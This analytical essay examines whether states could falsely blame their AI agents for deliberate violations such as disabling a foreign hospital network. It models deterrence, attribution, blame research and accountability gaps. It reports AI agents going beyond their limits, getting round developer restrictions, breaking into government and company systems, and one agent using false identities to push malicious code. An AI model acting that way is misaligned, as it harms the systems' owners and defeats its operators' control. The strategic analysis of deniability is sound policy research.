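# Claims that an AI acted on its own as cover for deliberate state violations

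## What does it mean to blame the AI, and why might the claim be true?

An accident claim is a state's statement that its AI system broke an agreed limit, or attacked another state, without an order from anyone. AI systems sometimes act against the wishes of the people who run them, so other governments cannot dismiss such a claim without investigating it. But a government that did give the order can make the same claim, and outsiders have to work out whether it is true.

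Suppose states A and B have both declared they will not use AI against hospitals. A's military cyber unit runs an AI system that maps computer networks in B. The system enters the network of a hospital group in B and disables it, and the hospitals cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. B's investigators trace the intrusion to servers that A controls. A's foreign ministry acknowledges that the system is A's, but says that nobody ordered it to touch a hospital and that the unit has shut the system down.

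The declaration about hospitals is a red line, a stated limit whose violation should bring a response from other states. Disabling the network is a crossing, an act that violates a red line, whoever or whatever carried it out. B can establish the crossing without knowing A's intentions, but A's claim that it was an accident bears on how B should respond.

The system in this story is an AI agent. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that a chatbot produces text, while an agent also has a goal and tools for acting on the world, such as a web browser, login credentials or the ability to run code. The agent takes a step, observes the result and then picks the next step. The operator therefore sets the goal and provides the tools but doesn't choose each step. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's "autonomy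 always begins with something a human hands it", and that much of what looks like independence is the agent filling gaps that people left in their instructions.

Those gaps are useful to a government that wants plausible deniability, the ability to deny its part in an act without the evidence plainly contradicting it. Governments have traditionally had to distance themselves from such acts by using middlemen or unmarked uniforms. With an AI agent, some of that distance already exists, because the agent can commit a harmful act after receiving a genuinely harmless instruction.

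### Five explanations for one crossing

B's natural question is whether the hospital attack was an accident or a decision. At least five different histories could lie behind it.

It may have been an accident, a crossing that no one in A ordered, wanted or knowingly invited. In that case, the unit gave the agent a mapping task and sensible limits, and the agent got around those limits in a way its testers had not foreseen. The nearest real parallel is from June 2026, when an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine.

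Some genuine accidents come from carelessness. Nobody in A wanted the hospital to go dark, but the unit had skipped a test or left a connection open. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Meta attributed a break-in by one of its models to a "misconfiguration" during testing. In the same article, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer in this position to a tiger owner who put no lock on the cage. Such an owner doesn't intend the harm but knows that tigers are dangerous.

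An invited accident is harder to identify. Officials don't order the violation, but they make it likely by loosening limits or giving open-ended goals, because they would welcome it. A's commander might tell the unit to keep B's emergency services under strain and drop the rule that a person must approve each intrusion. No incriminating order would exist, because nobody mentioned hospitals. No publicly documented AI incident clearly fits this description, though the argument over safeguards after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 comes close. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from that break-in, so his complaint amounts to one of carelessness. But a military unit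 that switched off the same safeguards while its agent worked on a rival's networks might have a good deal to gain.

In a disguised decision, officials choose to commit a violation and then present it as an accident. For example, an officer picks a hospital as the target, an AI agent attacks it, and the ministry announces a malfunction. The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government systems could have been presented this way, though no state offered such an excuse. The attackers' AI mapped 21 connected systems and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days, and some reports described it as fully autonomous. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, disagreed. He said people had selected the targets, defined the objectives and persuaded the model that it was running an authorised security test,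 and the AI acted freely only within that mission. On that account, if the culprit had claimed that its agents acted on their own, it would have been lying about the most important point, who chose the targets.

Finally, someone outside A may have hijacked the agent. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker sent a digital token to Bankr, an assistant that carries out financial transactions on command. The token unlocked elevated permissions, and the attacker took about 175,000 dollars. The article compares an agent to a device with a text-based remote control that an intruder can use as easily as the owner. A criminal group or a third state could take over A's agent in the same way and use it against B.

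The ministry's statement that "Nobody in our government ordered it" is true of the genuine accident, careless or not, the invited accident and the hijacking. It is a lie only in the case of the disguised decision. B could therefore be satisfied that the statement was accurate and still know little about how much blame A deserves, or whether to ask A for repairs, tighter controls or help in finding a hijacker. Nelson expects the argument over companies to depend on what they knew, what they understood could happen and what guardrails existed. Those questions apply equally well to a government.

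Official definitions have begun to distinguish some of these cases. On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises these as significant actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. This definition excludes hijacking and disguised decisions, but it appears to include invited accidents, since no operator directs them. The guidance is meant for people who train and test agents, who have no reason to invite an accident, and diplomats would need to add to it before they could use it.

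### Denying the act and denying the choice

A government accused of an attack can deny carrying it out, as both Iran and Ukraine did after a drone attack on a military facility in Kuwait killed two Italians. Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson called the attack a false flag, meaning an operation disguised as someone else's work, and said he could not rule out Ukrainian involvement. UNN's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded to Iran's accusations* reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry denied involvement and suggested that the false flag might be Iran's own.

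When State A says "it was our system, but we did not order it", it admits that the crossing happened, that the agent belonged to A, and that B's investigators were right about the servers, but it denies having chosen the crossing. That settles attribution in the investigator's sense of finding out who did something. The remaining dispute is about what people in A intended and allowed. B cannot determine that from network traffic, and A holds the records that would settle it.

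A government can also use the two denials in sequence, because investigators sometimes cannot tell whose agent they are looking at. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) describes failed attempts by agents to break into American and Canadian government websites. The researchers who studied the attempts could not confidently name who was responsible, though the evidence pointed to Google and OpenAI agents. A government suspected of a similar attack could deny the act while the doubt lasted, then say its AI had acted on its own once the doubt ended, though it would lose some credibility.

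An accident claim requires that nobody gave the order, so it is also different from blaming an AI for bad advice. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) relays a CNN report whose sources said that the United States nearly attacked a Chinese ship because it believed the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components. If the attack had gone ahead, Washington might well have blamed the AI, but people would have given the order.

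The idea that autonomous systems would suit deniable acts dates back to at least November 2014. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) described such weapons as ideal proxies for a "perfect crime". They compared the weapons to other deniable agents, including the Bay of Pigs invaders of 1961 and the unidentified pro-Russian forces in Crimea in 2014. This may not be the first statement of the idea, but it is unusually complete because it covers both denying responsibility for the machine and denying that the violation was deliberate. They asked whether an unmarked drone crossing a border would be a mistake or an act of aggression, and whose. Even if investigators traced the machine to a government, that government could dismiss the violation as an unfortunate malfunction.

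Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop running. Englert and colleagues derived from this that no program can always determine whether another piece of software will ever execute a particular harmful instruction. They imagined a robot guard that must release an engineer if her railway software is safe and hold her if it is malicious. In some cases the guard will either make the wrong decision or never reach one, even with all the relevant information. A government could cite this result to claim that its weapon's crime was provably unavoidable.

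Englert and colleagues rightly say that this misconstrues the result, and they grant that hard cases may be rare and artificial. The theorem guarantees that such a case exists somewhere, but it gives no reason to think that the hospital in B was one. A state that wanted to deny the choice in 2026 would have little use for the theorem anyway, since it could point to actual incidents.

### What AI agents did in 2026

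The Australian break-in is the best documented of these incidents, apart from the one at Hugging Face. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the site had repeatedly refused the agent and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI, a company rather than a state, denied having chosen the break-in, saying that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian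 government health portal* (2026).

The harm was small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records. Accounts of the agents' other activity in Australia differ slightly. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, called the contacts with three further health and crime-statistics sites "entirely normal", but one of them was the health institute where the agent first tried to access non-public data, according to the later timeline.

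How long everyone took to notice is the more useful finding here. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions" of agent runs. The company emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Australia's own systems had detected nothing. A state could therefore be honestly ignorant for weeks of what its agent had done, and a late accident claim is no proof of a false one. (The hospital in B would at least know at once that something was wrong.)

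OpenAI agents also acted on three US government websites over the summer without the company's knowledge, Conger, Swanson and Kang reported in late September in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue*. According to Transluce, an AI research firm, the agents tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website for data from its civil rights office, took data from the Census Bureau's site with login credentials they had found online, and posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on a forum. OpenAI confirmed the last two, said none of it amounted to a breach, and had told the agencies only in the preceding weeks. The agencies played the matter down, and the Education Department said its reviews had found no evidence of any impact. Transluce described thousands of requests from agents that were apparently getting round their developers'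 restrictions. It had also found such behaviour going back to at least March, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. Transluce's findings add weight to the record because it is an outside party and did not depend on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI has disclosed the most incidents, but other developers have had them too. According to Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 140,000 cybersecurity test runs after the Hugging Face affair and found that some of its models had crossed from the simulated environment into real systems, breaking into three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the faulty tests back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone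 unnoticed for about three months. By 11 August, Meta had confirmed that one of its models got onto the internet during a test and exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. Google had made a similar disclosure by late September. Conger and colleagues write that in all these cases the developers learned only afterwards what their agents had been doing.

The only figures that resemble a rate come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July it set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects and people, 19 actions in all. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial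 products, because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see the agents' full abilities. That warning is fair for commercial products, but a military cyber unit would probably also give its agents internet access and remove the safeguards that block hacking. The test conditions may therefore be closer to those in the hospital case than an ordinary chatbot's conditions are.

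The incidents make A's statement possible, and for some kinds of crossing quite believable. Agents with dull assignments have broken into government systems, and their operators have found out late. The incidents give weaker support to the hospital story. Most of these agents were seeking information, usually the answer to a question or a test, and none is reported to have shut down a service that people depended on. The British agent with its malicious code came closest to sabotage, and it was working on a hacking exercise at the time. So far, the public record contains no case of an agent disabling a hospital when it was only mapping networks.

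### Whether a government has made the claim

No government appears to have claimed that an incident involving its own AI system was an accident. News searches on 4 December 2026 found no such claim, though they would miss private diplomatic messages and could miss statements in smaller outlets. In the Australian and US cases, the governments were the ones affected and a private company explained what had happened. In Taiwan's case, the authorities named no culprit, so nobody had to give an explanation.

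The closest case is the British institute's report of 4 August, in which a government body announced, unprompted, that agents under its control had acted against real people outside their instructions. But the agents had crossed no red line, and the institute found that no harm had resulted. It had set out to measure their full abilities and had not intended them to leave the exercise, so it had little to lose by being candid. State A would have far more to lose, because its agent was inside a foreign hospital's network.

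## What would a state gain by blaming the AI, and would it be believed?

The attraction of the excuse is easiest to see as a sum. Go back to state A before the hospital attack, and suppose this time that its leaders are thinking of ordering it. They expect to gain something, perhaps a few days in which the other country's emergency services can't cope with anything else. They also expect investigators to trace the agent to them. They can still deny that they chose the target. If they care only about gains and losses, they will give the order when

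B > (1 − q)P + qR + C

B is the gain from the crossing, and P is the punishment that other states impose for a crossing they think deliberate. R is their milder response to one they accept as an accident, q is the chance that they accept it, and C is what it costs to make the accident claim at all. (To keep the letters apart, call the country that lost its hospital network the victim.)

Suppose B is 3, P is 10 and R is 1, in whatever units the leaders use to compare them. Without an excuse they would lose 10 to gain 3, so they leave the hospital alone. If making the excuse loses them nothing (C = 0), their expected loss from the attack is 10 − 9q, which drops below 3 once q passes 7/9, or about 78 per cent. Above that, deterrence fails. If making the excuse loses them 1, the break-even chance rises to 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

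In general, the state gains from the crossing once q exceeds (P + C − B)/(P − R). Doubling the punishment to 20, with C still at zero, would move the break-even point to 17/19, which is also about 89 per cent. In this example, then, adding one unit to the cost of the claim raises the break-even point roughly as much as adding ten units to the punishment. Raising P cannot deter a government that is sure other states will accept its story, because it never expects to be punished. Only C and R can deter such a government. Once C and R together equal the gain, the state no longer benefits from the crossing, however likely others are to believe its excuse, though a high R also penalises states whose agents really did misbehave.

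An excuse seems unlikely to have a 78 per cent chance of convincing a suspicious rival. The figure is high because the punishment in the example is more than three times the gain, which leaves a wide margin of deterrence. If the crossing were worth 9 to state A, a free excuse would need to work only one time in nine. The excuse therefore matters most where deterrence was already weak.

The calculation also changes once a government has crossed a red line and been caught, because it can then choose only what to say. It does better making the claim than not making it whenever q(P − R) exceeds C, and with C at 1, q again needs to exceed only one in nine. Governments that never planned to use the excuse would therefore probably try it anyway, so the victim learns little from state A's claim alone.

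In an invited accident, officials loosen the agent's limits, and the crossing then happens only some of the time. The gain and the losses both arise only when it happens, so its probability cancels out of the inequality. But q is higher than for an ordered crossing, because there is no order to leak or intercept. In exchange, the officials give up control over which target the agent hits and when.

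This analysis treats the response as either P or R, but governments often settle on something in between. It also gives q a single value, though allies, rivals and the public at home may believe different things.

### What the claim costs

A government that says its AI agent disabled a hospital unprompted is making an embarrassing admission to everyone, including its allies, that it does not control its own weapons. One of the five imagined crises in Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) involves such an admission. The United States and China agree to a ceasefire, but an American autonomous submersible that has lost contact sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to reveal that they can't call off their submersibles until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks. Leys connects this to Thomas Schelling's point that coercion requires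 credible assurances as well as credible threats. Other states have little reason to make concessions to a state whose machines may attack regardless.

In another of his scenarios, Leys mentions that a government could respond to an accident claim by asking for international inspections and the withdrawal of the weapons concerned. An inspection could hurt a cyber unit more than the sanctions, because the records that would support its story also contain its tools, its other targets and the networks it has already entered. State A could refuse, but that would make its story harder to believe. C and q therefore tend to move together, and a government that keeps C low will usually have to accept a less believable claim.

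Compensation is part of R if others extract it from state A after accepting its story, and part of C if state A offers it at once to make the story look sincere. Counting the same payment in both would make the excuse look less attractive than it is.

The claim also becomes less believable with repeated use. Suppose others accept the first one with a chance of 90 per cent. The expected cost, leaving C aside, is 1.9 against a gain of 3, so the crossing is worthwhile. If they would accept a second claim with a chance of only 70 per cent, the expected cost rises to 3.7 and the crossing is no longer worthwhile. State A therefore has one good use of the excuse, and if it uses it on a hospital, it won't have it for something it wants more. Worse, if its agent later does run out of control, it faces the expected cost of 3.7 for an event it never wanted. How quickly others would stop believing the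 excuse is hard to guess. OpenAI's run of disclosures is a poor guide, because the company had nothing obvious to gain from the incidents, whereas the state would be claiming a second accident that benefited it.

Finally, blaming the AI undermines any message the act was meant to send. If state A attacked the hospital to frighten the victim into dropping a policy, the victim has to understand that state A did it on purpose and might do it again. State A could apologise in public and hint at the truth in private, but each hint is evidence against the apology. Owning a machine nobody can control might also frighten the victim, which would restore some of the threat but reduce trust further. On the whole, the excuse works best for violations that benefit the state through the damage they do, such as stealing files or delaying a deployment, and poorly for intimidation.

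Individual officials may benefit from blaming the AI even if the state doesn't. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "accountability sink" for a system, such as an opaque algorithm, whose structure absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer for the outcome. It also discusses an argument by the organisation scholars Vesa and Tienari that some organisations exploit this lack of accountability strategically. The paper draws on published research, one open-source agent and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and it focuses mostly on regulators and similar bodies that need to find someone who can answer for a decision. A foreign government doesn't need to find that person, because it can impose sanctions on the whole state. An accountability sink would therefore do more to protect a commander from his own superiors than to protect state A from the victim.

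### When the victim doesn't know who attacked

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to model a related problem, in which a victim must decide whom to punish on uncertain evidence. There are several potential attackers and one defender, and at most one attacker, chosen by chance, gets an opportunity to attack. The defender does not see whether that attacker takes it. She sees only a signal, which represents everything her investigators can learn, such as the systems attacked, the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal is "business as usual". She then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

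The attackers and the defender each follow a cutoff rule. Each attacker's gain from attacking, x, is measured relative to the harm retaliation would do him. He attacks if x is larger than the amount by which attacking raises his chance of suffering retaliation. Only the increase matters, because the defender may retaliate against him by mistake even if he does nothing. The defender receives y from retaliating against the guilty party and y − 1 from retaliating against an innocent one, so she retaliates only when her probability that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is one quarter, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

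She can go wrong in three ways, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each:

- A false alarm is a perceived attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database, and it turned out that hackers hired by Michigan's Democratic Party were simulating one.
- A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage from within.
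- Misidentification is blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators first attributed a series of intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic came from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Stuxnet is the closest case to an accident claim. Its victims mistook a deliberate attack for a series of technical problems without anyone having to suggest that explanation.

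The central result concerns how attackers affect each other. If one of them becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more after every signal of an attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more. Alexander Wolitzky gave the practical version in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*: if the United States instinctively retaliates against Russia and China after every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity. (Some attackers help this along with a false flag, by imitating the usual suspects.)

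Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks if the defender gets no worse at telling attackers apart. But they also construct cases in which better detection weakens deterrence. In one, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and one of its signals can come only from a Saudi attack. Israel attacks in four fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected attacks look like Saudi ones. The signal that used to prove a Saudi attack no longer does, so Iran stops retaliating after that signal. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes Iran less sure of its evidence against Israel too. In the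 end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

The other case needs only one suspect. Say the United States sees an attack that seems to come from North Korean servers but could be a false alarm. In the example, North Korea attacks in a quarter of its opportunities, and the United States retaliates two thirds of the time when it sees the servers. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they manage to find it in a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea attacked. When they don't, they start to think a real North Korean attack would probably have contained it, and the United States retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea then raises its rate of attack from a quarter to a third.

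That result depends on the defender deciding after each attack whether to retaliate. If she can commit in advance, all the attackers attack less. Her best commitment is to retaliate more after the clearest signals, and it may involve retaliating less than before after ambiguous ones, because a larger share of those are false alarms once attacks are less frequent.

### When the victim doesn't know whether anyone chose it

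In the hospital case, the victim knows whose agent it was. The model doesn't directly represent doubt about intent, but its single-suspect example can be adapted. In that example, a false alarm is a sign of an attack when nobody attacked. If a false alarm instead means a sign of a deliberate attack when nobody chose to attack, it covers genuine accidents. Some of the results still hold under this definition, but others change in ways that matter for the excuse.

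State A can no longer use another country as cover, so it uses the record of AI agents instead, its own and everyone else's. This partly reverses the relation between attackers in the original model, where an aggressive neighbour gives cover. If investigators catch a neighbour disguising a deliberate decision as an accident, the next accident claim would probably be harder to believe, whoever makes it. Cover comes instead from neighbours and companies whose agents really do misbehave. On this view, the incidents of 2026 raised q for every government at once.

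State A also has some control over the rate of false alarms, which the model treats as fixed. A government that runs badly tested agents with few limits causes more genuine accidents, and each one makes it easier to pass off a later disguised decision as an accident. The proof that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence therefore implies that stricter limits on military agents would deter disguised decisions even if investigators got no better at spotting lies.

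Some of the changes favour the victim. In the model, the defender holds back because she may punish a country that did nothing. A victim that punishes state A for an accident is too harsh, but it still punishes the country whose agent did the damage. That is a smaller mistake, so the victim can act on weaker evidence or choose a response between R and P. Doubt about intent should therefore weaken deterrence less than equal doubt about the attacker's identity, at least where the harm is serious.

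Intercepted orders still pose the same problem of partial evidence as the snippet of code. If the victim becomes able to intercept a quarter of such orders, it will be certain an attack was deliberate when it finds one and more inclined to accept an accident when it finds none. With the example's numbers, which are only illustrative, state A would then order more attacks than before. The victim could avoid this by committing in advance to some response after any such crossing. Still, if investigators publicize that they can find orders, finding none will look more like evidence of an accident.

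In the model, suspects do not communicate before the defender acts. Baliga and colleagues suggest adding communication as an extension, and observe that each attacker would send only messages that minimise his own risk of retaliation. An accident claim is such a message. Guilty and innocent suspects have the same reason to make it, so any credibility it has must come from what the sender gives up by making it or from accompanying evidence.

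### Accepting a claim that nobody can check

So far q has meant something like belief. Leys shows why a government might accept an accident claim without believing it. In his opening scenario, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace, with several prominent politicians on board. Russia says it doesn't know why the battery fired but suspects a malfunction in the autonomous targeting system, and nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty, and the American public sides with Turkey.

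Washington would rather not fight Russia. Leys writes that the claim offers a way out whether or not it is true, because the United States can point to the possible accident, say that neither law nor morality requires a military response, and press for diplomacy. He sums up the logic as "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." In such a crisis, the chance that the excuse is accepted depends less on the evidence than on how badly the audience wants to avoid a war. Countries are more reluctant to fight a nuclear-armed state than a small one, so a nuclear-armed state would find it easier to get its excuse accepted.

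Leys also raises the objection that national leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible whether or not the incident was an accident, and may want to retaliate to keep their credibility. In another of his scenarios, the same kind of uncertainty makes matters worse. An American drone fires on a Chinese air-defence system during a period of tension, the clash destroys both machines along with their logs, each side accuses the other of provoking it, and war follows. The scenarios differ mainly in their audience, since a third country looking for a reason to stay out hears Russia's claim, while in the Pacific only the two rivals judge what happened.

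These are thought experiments by a law student with a background in security studies, and he offers them as informed guesses. In a real case from July 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, relying on an automated system that had misidentified a civilian airliner, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 passengers. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, says the United States insisted the shooting was accidental, while Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate aggression. People fired the missile, so the United States was claiming a mistake, not that a machine had acted alone. Still, the case suggests that between enemies q may start low and stay low.

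### Experiments on blame and delegation

Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments that bear on parts of the sum, mostly with members of the public. Many of these experiments tell participants as a fact that the machine acted by itself. They can therefore measure how much that fact softens a judgment, which is the difference between P and R, but not whether people would believe a suspect who claimed it.

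Rael Dawtry, a psychologist at the University of Essex, presented scenarios to more than 400 people, according to the university's release *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024). In one scenario, an armed humanoid robot was on a raid against a terrorist compound when its machine guns went off and killed a teenage girl. Participants blamed the robot more when the description made it sound more sophisticated, though the outcome was identical. In other experiments, people blamed simple factory machines more when the researchers called them "autonomous robots" instead of "machines". An earlier study by Douglas Gillan and colleagues, which showed 164 people several workplace accidents, found something similar. People blamed robots only if they believed them to be autonomous, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when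 they're autonomous* (2019). A foreign ministry using these findings to shift blame would describe its system as an autonomous agent whenever it could.

Blaming the machine helps its owner only if people then blame the owner less, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. People judged humans and machines by the same standard and blamed whichever had broken a norm. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less for the other. These results suggest the excuse can work unless the human has also broken a norm, for instance by removing a safeguard. But Leys cites a study in which people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for bad outcomes, including lethal malfunctions, when autonomous weapons were used.

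Little of this applies directly to governments. The participants were dividing blame for an event whose facts they had no reason to doubt, and they had nothing at stake. A victim state can decide on sanctions without dividing the guilt between an officer and a machine. The findings may apply better to the victim state's public, which could press its leaders less hard for retaliation if it saw the AI agent as the culprit.

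Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka studied attitudes before any harm occurs. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports their June 2022 experiment with 999 American adults, who read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria and chose whether the commander should strike with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The researchers varied the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. One group read that the risk was equal for both drones, and another read the same but also learned that military officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians.

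When the text did not state the risk, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Support for it rose sharply when it was even modestly safer than the other drone. Telling people about the accountable officers made no significant difference, and not because they thought responsibility would be clear anyway. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought legal accountability was harder to assign for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55 per cent said the same of moral responsibility. These beliefs did not predict which drone they preferred.

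A further sample of 300 gave estimates that are more relevant to the accident claim. They put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. People who already expect these weapons to go wrong should find it easier to believe that one did. But the experiment measured support for using a weapon, not blame afterwards, and all the respondents were American. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which introduces a newer cross-national experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann, warns that the "terrorist" targets common in earlier studies may also have inflated approval. People would react differently to a strike on a hospital, and might also do so if the target were a rival's ministry of defence.

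Erik Lin-Greenberg studied people closer to those who would advise on a response. He used simulated wargames, surveys and discussions to compare how militaries react to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft in similar circumstances. According to an essay in The Forge that summarises his findings, losing a drone tended to provoke less aggressive retaliation. The essay also gives real cases on both sides. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due and used cyberattacks instead. In February 2018, though, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace and still bombed the base in Syria it had come from.

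Wargames resemble government decisions more than online questionnaires do. But Lin-Greenberg's wargames varied what the victim had lost, while an accident claim is about who chose to inflict the loss. His result suggests that a state could more easily get its excuse accepted after wrecking a machine than after stopping ambulances, because the victim would be less angry.

Experiments on delegation study the person tempted to break the rules. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but more than 84 per cent cheated when they delegated the reporting to a machine and could set its goal somewhere between accuracy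 and profit, without telling it to lie. When explicitly instructed to cheat, large language models were far more likely than human agents to comply in full. Guardrails reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The goal-setting result is a small-scale example of an invited accident. It suggests that the state's calculation should include the reluctance of the people who have to give the order, and that a vague goal removes much of that reluctance. It is uncertain how much of this applies to a government. The participants were anonymous and played for small sums, while a military operation passes through planners, lawyers and commanders, any of whom may object or keep notes. But officials can share a vague instruction more comfortably than an order to attack a hospital, and people in a large organisation have many opportunities to leave something unsaid.

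The best test of whether people would believe such a claim comes from domestic politics. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real scandals, then a hypothetical reply from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. The false denial raised support for the politician, including among people of other parties, and it worked better than silence or an apology. It worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

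Here the excuse finally comes from someone with a motive to lie, and some people accept it. Voters are still easier to convince than a foreign ministry, which has intelligence services and its own copy of the network traffic, and which loses something real if it excuses a rival. The result for video doesn't fully apply either. Those politicians were denying the act, which a recording can contradict. State A has already admitted that its agent made the hospital's screens go dark, so a recording of that would not contradict its account. To contradict the accident claim, the victim would need evidence of what people in state A intended, which is much harder to film.

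## Who is responsible when nobody gave the order?

When state A's foreign ministry says that nobody ordered the attack on the hospital, it implies that nobody is responsible. That may be true of the people in the cyber unit and still false of the state, because different legal rules apply to people and states. The idea that a machine can leave nobody to blame comes from a debate about the responsibility of individuals.

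### The argument for an accountability gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the argument in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. We hold an operator responsible for what a machine does because he knows how it behaves and can control it. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, so neither has enough control to be fairly blamed. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept an accountability gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for harm the machines cause.

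Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could choose badly, and blaming them for its later choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent the weapon out, but if it really picks its own targets, his orders didn't determine whom it killed. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow adds, from the ethics of war, that a side may fight only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

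Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that the law leaves a gap in responsibility for a robot's actions. A war crime requires a guilty mind, which a robot doesn't have. Commanders can be guilty of crimes by subordinates whom they failed to stop or punish, but this rule doesn't cover robots because a robot can't commit a crime. Civil suits don't fill the gap, since American law largely protects the military and its contractors from them.

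Sparrow and Human Rights Watch argued that the gap in responsibility is a reason not to use these weapons. A government that claims an accident uses their reasoning but leaves out their conclusion that state A was wrong to send out an agent nobody could answer for.

Matthias's argument is strong if blame requires foreseeing the particular harm, but much weaker if foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. We blame an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, even though he doesn't know which neighbour it will maul. Similarly, nobody in state A's unit could have predicted that the agent would enter this hospital on this day, but after the incidents of 2026, anyone running such an agent knows that it may get around its limits.

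### Human mistakes and machine mistakes

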